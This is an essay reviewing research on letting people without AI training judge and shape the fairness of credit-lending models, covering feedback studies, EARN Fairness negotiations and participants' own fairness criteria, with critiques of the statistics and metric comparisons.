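Taka and colleagues conclude that user feedback "can improve fairness metrics", especially the average odds difference and counterfactual fairness. They measured counterfactual fairness by changing an applicant's protected attribute and checking whether the decision changed.

Study 2 gives twelve results for each metric, one for each combination of three attributes, two methods, and two types of model (global and personal). Counterfactual fairness improved in eight, never by more than 2.2%. The average odds difference improved in six. The demographic parity ratio, which participants could see throughout, improved in two, one of them by 0.04%.

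So the conclusion is true as worded, since "can" requires only some successes, but it doesn't show that collecting feedback is likely to make a lender's model fairer. With this many combinations of metric, attribute and method, some would show improvement even if the feedback were noise. As in 2022, the researchers don't report a comparison with random changes.

Comparing the two studies also can't show what effect the live metrics had, because the ratio for age already differed before anyone gave feedback, at 0.46 in study 1 and 0.68 in study 2. The researchers warn against comparing these baselines because study 1 used 70% of 100,000 records for training, while study 2 trained on 10,000. A fair test of live metrics would give everyone the same model and show the metrics to only half the participants.

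Percentage changes are misleading when the starting value is close to zero. In study 1, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances, started at 0.0004 for age, which is practically ideal. One global model moved it to about 0.002, a change of 404% in the table. The 2023 version describes changes of this kind as a "vast improvement" on age, although nothing of practical importance had happened.

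Small groups also add noise. Study 2 scored its models on 1,000 test applications, and the demographic parity ratio uses only the groups with the lowest and highest acceptance rates. If an age band held 40 people and the model accepted 14, accepting two fewer would cut the band's rate from 35% to 30%. If the top group's rate were 50%, the ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of age bands affects the metrics, and suggest asking users where to draw the bands.

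### How people went about it

Participants in study 2 used the metrics, but many also relied on their own judgement of the applications. When asked how they had checked fairness, 39 mentioned the bar charts of acceptances by group, 36 the demographic parity ratio and 29 the average odds difference. In addition, 35 said they had looked through applications and judged them intuitively, and 27 had sorted or filtered the list to find patterns.

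Participants often changed the weights of attributes that fairness metrics usually ignore. In study 1, the most commonly adjusted weight was car ownership, which 39 people changed, cutting it by 63% on average. Twenty-two changed income, roughly quadrupling its weight on average. In study 2, 39 people changed income and 28 changed car ownership. The researchers think participants may have been judging affordability, as in 2022. Giving less weight to car ownership and more to income is a sensible approach to lending, but none of the metrics takes this into account.

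In study 2, 44 people changed the weight for age, more than changed any other weight. The researchers take this to mean that all 44 wanted age to count for less, but the average change was only −1.5%, so some may well have raised it. The table gives an infinite average change for gender, which happens when somebody raises a weight from zero.

Participants found the task hard, rating its mental demand at 17.2 out of 21 on average. In their comments, 21 people called the interface complex or confusing and 17 complained of too much information or too little time, though 11 praised it as simple and clear. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour for the task instead of 20 minutes. That seems right to me, and the short session could reasonably explain the disappointing metrics, since people may need practice before they can use live feedback well.

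The researchers list other limits: the samples were small, lending was the only domain, and everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people commented on the same ones. The training data for the global models therefore contained repeated records, sometimes with conflicting labels, and covered a narrower set of cases than one would expect from the number of participants.

### Feedback that makes a model less fair

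A participant can make a model less fair by accident or on purpose. Taka and colleagues discuss "bad actors" who could inject more unfairness. Label flipping would make this easy, since a user who wanted to deny a group loans would only need to mark the group's accepted applications as unfair.

The researchers propose identifying people who consistently give bad feedback, then ignoring them and discarding their personal models. A milder option is to leave out individual pieces of feedback. Both approaches need a definition of bad feedback, which they admit depends on the choice of metric. In study 2, for example, the average personal model was better on age by the average odds difference but worse by the demographic parity ratio. A filter based on one metric would therefore keep feedback that a filter based on the other would discard.

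A metric also can't be used to tell why users marked a decision. Two users might mark the same acceptances, one because they sincerely believe the bank lends to people who can't afford it, the other because they dislike the applicants. If a lender keeps only the feedback that raises its chosen metric, the metric will probably rise, but the lender will have decided what counts as fair before consulting anyone. It could have adjusted the model to the metric directly, without asking users.

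## What do people without AI training count as fair, and can they agree?

A lender could ask people what they mean by fairness instead of choosing a metric itself. Early on, Stumpf and her colleagues asked six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank, in workshops described in *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022). The workshops led to an interface called FairHIL.

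The data scientists leaned towards group fairness and wanted objective metrics for it. They mostly avoided individual fairness, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" The loan officers agreed that bias against groups mattered but focused on individual fairness, especially whether each applicant could afford the loan. Each profession met as one group, so a persuasive colleague could have swayed the rest. The contrast weakened when eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried FairHIL, because all nine data scientists said they would use its tool for comparing similar applicants.

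FairHIL offered data scientists five metrics but gave loan officers only the difference between groups' acceptance rates, because that metric was simple. This was an odd choice, since the loan officers cared most about individuals. Four of the eight loan officers said they would use FairHIL's tool for building their own measure, and they wanted to add affordability.

### Choosing between eight metrics

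Luo and colleagues designed EARN Fairness for people with no AI background. EARN stands for its four steps: explain, ask, review and negotiate. In an individual session, participants explore explanations of fairness metrics and say which three they prefer, how much unfairness they would tolerate, and why. They then meet as a team to review the metric definitions and negotiate a choice.

The researchers tried this with 18 people recruited through public and university social media. Their average age was 28, and all but one had a degree. The paper calls them decision subjects, though nobody's own credit depended on the result.

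The study used a credit rating model, a logistic regression trained on the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 people rated as good or bad credit risks. The model correctly rated 76% of the 200 people in the test set. Participants could check its fairness by gender, age (under 25 or not) and foreign worker status.

The interface explained each metric with a plain definition and a chart. Participants who were still unsure about a group metric could open a picture of the calculation, which showed every applicant as an icon sorted into coloured boxes. A slider set the tolerance, and a metric's dot turned red when the model exceeded that tolerance. Participants could also change a rating or a prediction and watch the group metrics update.

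| Metric | What it compares | First choice of | In the top three of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Groups' rates of good ratings, among people who match on a factor such as employment | 7 | 15 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each person's rating before and after switching a protected attribute | 6 | 8 |
| Consistency | Each person's rating and those of the five most similar people | 5 | 10 |
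| Equalised odds | Groups' true and false positive rates, taking the larger gap | 1 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | Groups' true positive rates | 1 | 7 |
| Outcome test | How often a good rating is correct in each group | 0 | 3 |
| Predictive equality | Groups' false positive rates | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Groups' overall rates of good ratings | 0 | 2 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. One of them also said the next choice should depend on how many people had good credit, and the table counts all three metrics this person named.

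Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the most widely used metric in AI fairness research. Luo and colleagues conclude that the preferences of people without AI training appear to differ from expert practice, but they did not give experts the same task. Experts may use demographic parity because it is easy to calculate and fits legal requirements, even if they would rank another metric as fairer.

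The researchers also stress that participants did not agree, but the rankings overlap a good deal. Fifteen of the 18 participants ranked conditional statistical parity in their top three. The researchers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, and conditional statistical parity scored 36, ahead of consistency (23) and counterfactual fairness (21).

### The reasons people gave

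Participants who favoured conditional statistical parity thought job, savings and credit history were legitimate grounds for a decision. One manager wanted to be compared with other managers. Another participant objected that matching people on credit history and employment isn't fair, because age affects both. The invented lender in the first section passed this metric while giving one group far fewer loans.

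Supporters of counterfactual fairness said that gender, age and foreign worker status should make no difference. Some also found it more objective than consistency. Supporters of consistency liked being able to compare themselves with people at their own level, but five participants worried about how it defines "similar".

The study's version of counterfactual fairness was a weak test, because it switched the protected attribute and left everything else about the person unchanged. A model that doesn't use gender as an input passes automatically, even if its predictions for men and women differ greatly. The model in the study gave the protected attributes almost no weight, so switching one changed very few predictions, and one participant who noticed this doubted that the metric was very useful.

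### Were they stricter than the law?

On average, participants would tolerate a difference of 9.28 percentage points between groups and 13 points between subgroups. Luo and colleagues describe these thresholds as relatively strict compared with the law and most practice. But the 0.8 threshold they attribute to US law is a ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with the participants' thresholds, which are differences.

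The participants' average threshold, a gap of 9.28 points, is stricter than the four-fifths rule only when the most favoured group's acceptance rate is above 46.4%. If that rate is 80%, a 9.28-point gap gives a ratio of 0.88, which passes the rule's 0.8 minimum. If the rate is 30%, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.69, which fails. Participants also applied their thresholds to gaps in error rates, which the four-fifths rule does not cover.

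Individual thresholds for group fairness ranged from 0 to 30 points. Most people left some room for unfairness because they thought perfection was impossible.

### Three negotiations

The researchers split people with similar preferences across three teams of six so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person missed the session, leaving 17 participants. Every member had to approve their team's result, and the researchers did not intervene.

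Team 1 voted for subgroup fairness over group fairness and voted out the less popular metrics, but then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member complained that under group metrics, someone with the same income could get credit ahead of him by belonging to a favoured group. Another replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and to check counterfactual fairness when somebody complained.

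In Team 2, each member presented and defended three metrics, and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. One member then proposed starting with conditional statistical parity and adding an individual metric. Five people wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric and one wanted consistency as well, so the team took both. The member who proposed this compromise had objected to conditional statistical parity in her individual session, and the agreement does not address the problem she had identified.

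Two members dominated Team 3's debate. The advocate of counterfactual fairness argued that the model should remove bias first and consider employment and other qualifications afterwards. The others accepted this, so the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, the reverse of the other teams' order.

All three teams therefore combined a group metric with an individual one. The unanimity rule encouraged this, since adding a metric let everyone keep something and dropping one risked a refusal. The researchers had also deliberately given each team a mix of preferences, which makes the similar results less surprising.

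### Does combining metrics settle the disagreement?

It settles what a lender should measure, which is useful, but it mostly postpones the decision about what to do when the measures conflict.

Suppose a model ignores gender and, among applicants with jobs, accepts 75 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, because the women have shorter credit histories. The model passes the study's counterfactual test but has a 15-point gap in conditional statistical parity. If the law allowed it, the lender could close the gap by setting a lower cut-off for women. But then some women would get loans that the model would refuse to men with identical details, so it would no longer pass the counterfactual test perfectly. Teams 1 and 2 would presumably prioritize closing the gap, while Team 3 would prioritize treating identical applicants alike. A model that relied less on credit history might do reasonably well on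 both measures, though it might be less accurate.

Luo and colleagues recognise that such conflicts may arise when developers optimise a model for particular metrics. They never asked a team to choose between two models that each failed a different part of the team's agreement, so no team had to face such a conflict.

The researchers report no agreed thresholds either. In Team 2, members' thresholds for subgroup fairness ranged from 0 to 30 points. Three members would have considered an eight-point gap fair and the other three would have considered it unfair, even though all six had accepted the same metrics.

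Team 1's complaints procedure has a different weakness. A rejected woman would win her appeal only if the model would have accepted her as a man. Since gender had almost no weight in this model, nearly every such appeal would fail.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and included no policymakers or lending experts. They also note that AI experts had defined all the metrics and that they tested only credit rating. Eight participants found the interface mentally demanding. One said of the metrics, "I can understand how they are calculated but don't know what the point is." Fujitsu and the University of Glasgow funded the work.

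### Different metrics for different attributes

EARN limited participants to three attributes and asked for one ranking of metrics for all three. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and the same four colleagues removed both restrictions. They recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours, again using the German data. Participants chose which of the 20 attributes mattered for fairness, paired those with metrics and set a threshold for each pair. They could also define their own metrics.

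The analysis covers 26 people, who selected about six attributes each. Gender and foreign worker status were the most common (21 people each), followed by age (20). Fifteen people selected having a registered telephone, which one participant called "just nonsense" as a basis for a credit rating. Participants often objected to an attribute because they considered it irrelevant to repaying a loan, whether or not the law protected it.

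Twenty of the 26 people used different metrics for different attributes. This makes the EARN agreements look less complete, because a team that accepts conditional statistical parity in general may still disagree about using it for age. Counterfactual fairness was now the most popular metric, with 31 of the 128 pairs, while conditional statistical parity had 18 and demographic parity had none. People who chose more attributes contributed more pairs, so they had more influence on these totals.

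Participants defined their own metric for 28 pairs, mostly by combining existing ones. They worked alone, so combining metrics isn't only a way to reach agreement, but they also gave up nothing by adding a metric. One participant mistakenly thought that satisfying either counterfactual fairness or consistency would make the other "also come true". A model that ignores gender can still give different ratings to two very similar people on either side of its cut-off. The researchers say all participants understood the tasks, but they judged this from spoken explanations, not a test.

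Ten people changed their priorities during the session. A lender that asks only once may therefore record a first impression.

The researchers left out four of the 30 participants who thought fairness meant basing decisions on whether people could afford the loan. They also dropped part of the data from three others, who wanted to keep certain attributes out of the model's training. These exclusions are defensible because the study was about the fairness of outcomes, but they affect the findings. Credit amount was the only attribute that none of the remaining 26 selected, and the excluded participants had favoured it, among others. Affordability had also been the criterion mentioned most often, by 26%, among the 388 online users who tested the end-user loan prototype in 2022.

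Thresholds were again strict on average. For counterfactual fairness on age, the average was 6%, meaning that switching someone's age group should change no more than 6% of ratings. The researchers compare this with a "legal benchmark" of 20%, which they derive from the 0.8 ratio. The comparison is again doubtful, because that ratio applies to groups' acceptance rates, not to how many individual ratings may change.

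### Letting people write their own criteria

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, by Luo, Satwik Ghanta, Nakao, Chollet and Stumpf, included the previously excluded views. Its 18 participants described fairness in their own words before they saw any metrics. Then, with help from software and a researcher, they turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check.

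Participants typically began by looking through the model's attributes and thinking about who might face bias. Thirteen considered other people's position, and five drew on their own disadvantages, such as being an immigrant. Many then decided for themselves whom to protect. One chose people under 25 and people over 65, whereas researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young.

The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied an existing metric, eight combined several, and six used a new formula for outcomes. The largest category, with 18 criteria from 12 people, concerned procedural fairness, or how the model reaches its decisions. Ten of these 18 excluded certain attributes from training. Others set rules for how attributes should be weighted, such as giving gender no weight and credit history the most.

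This is the most important change to the EARN results. All eight metrics on EARN's menu scored the model's decisions, so participants could not choose a rule about which information the model may use. A lender can check such a rule directly, at least in a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, as the example of the model that ignores gender shows.

Demographic parity also reappeared, and the most common combination paired it with counterfactual fairness, in three criteria from two people. One of them required that switching gender never change a rating and that men and women get good ratings at the same rate. These demands can conflict for a lender, so the conflict between the EARN teams can also exist within one person's idea of fairness.

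Thirteen participants set priorities among their criteria. Some said how many criteria must pass, and others required only the most important ones to pass. These rules go further than the EARN agreements towards settling which criteria should be given up when not all can be met, but each person decided alone, so it is unknown whether a group could agree on such a rule.

Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test of fairness concepts, which is good evidence that people can learn them in a session of about an hour and a half. But they had a lot of help. The most common procedural request was to leave attributes out of training, which the software could not do, so researchers wrote code for it during the sessions. When the data contained nobody from a group that a participant wanted to check, the software generated artificial applicants, so the score for that group is weak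 evidence of how the model treats real people.

The researchers recommend tools that let people protect any group they choose, set rules for how the model uses information, and move back and forth as their ideas develop. They acknowledge that they studied one domain with a small sample, and that recruiting in person probably made the sample less diverse.

### From fairness to other harms

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026, with Stumpf as last author) widens the question from fairness to an AI system's benefits and harms. The researchers held co-design workshops with end users and decision subjects who had no AI expertise, using two health-related prediction systems as examples. Participants wanted to take part in audits and were good at identifying a system's possible effects, including some that existing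 lists of AI harms do not cover. They needed help carrying out an audit, especially measuring the effects they had identified.
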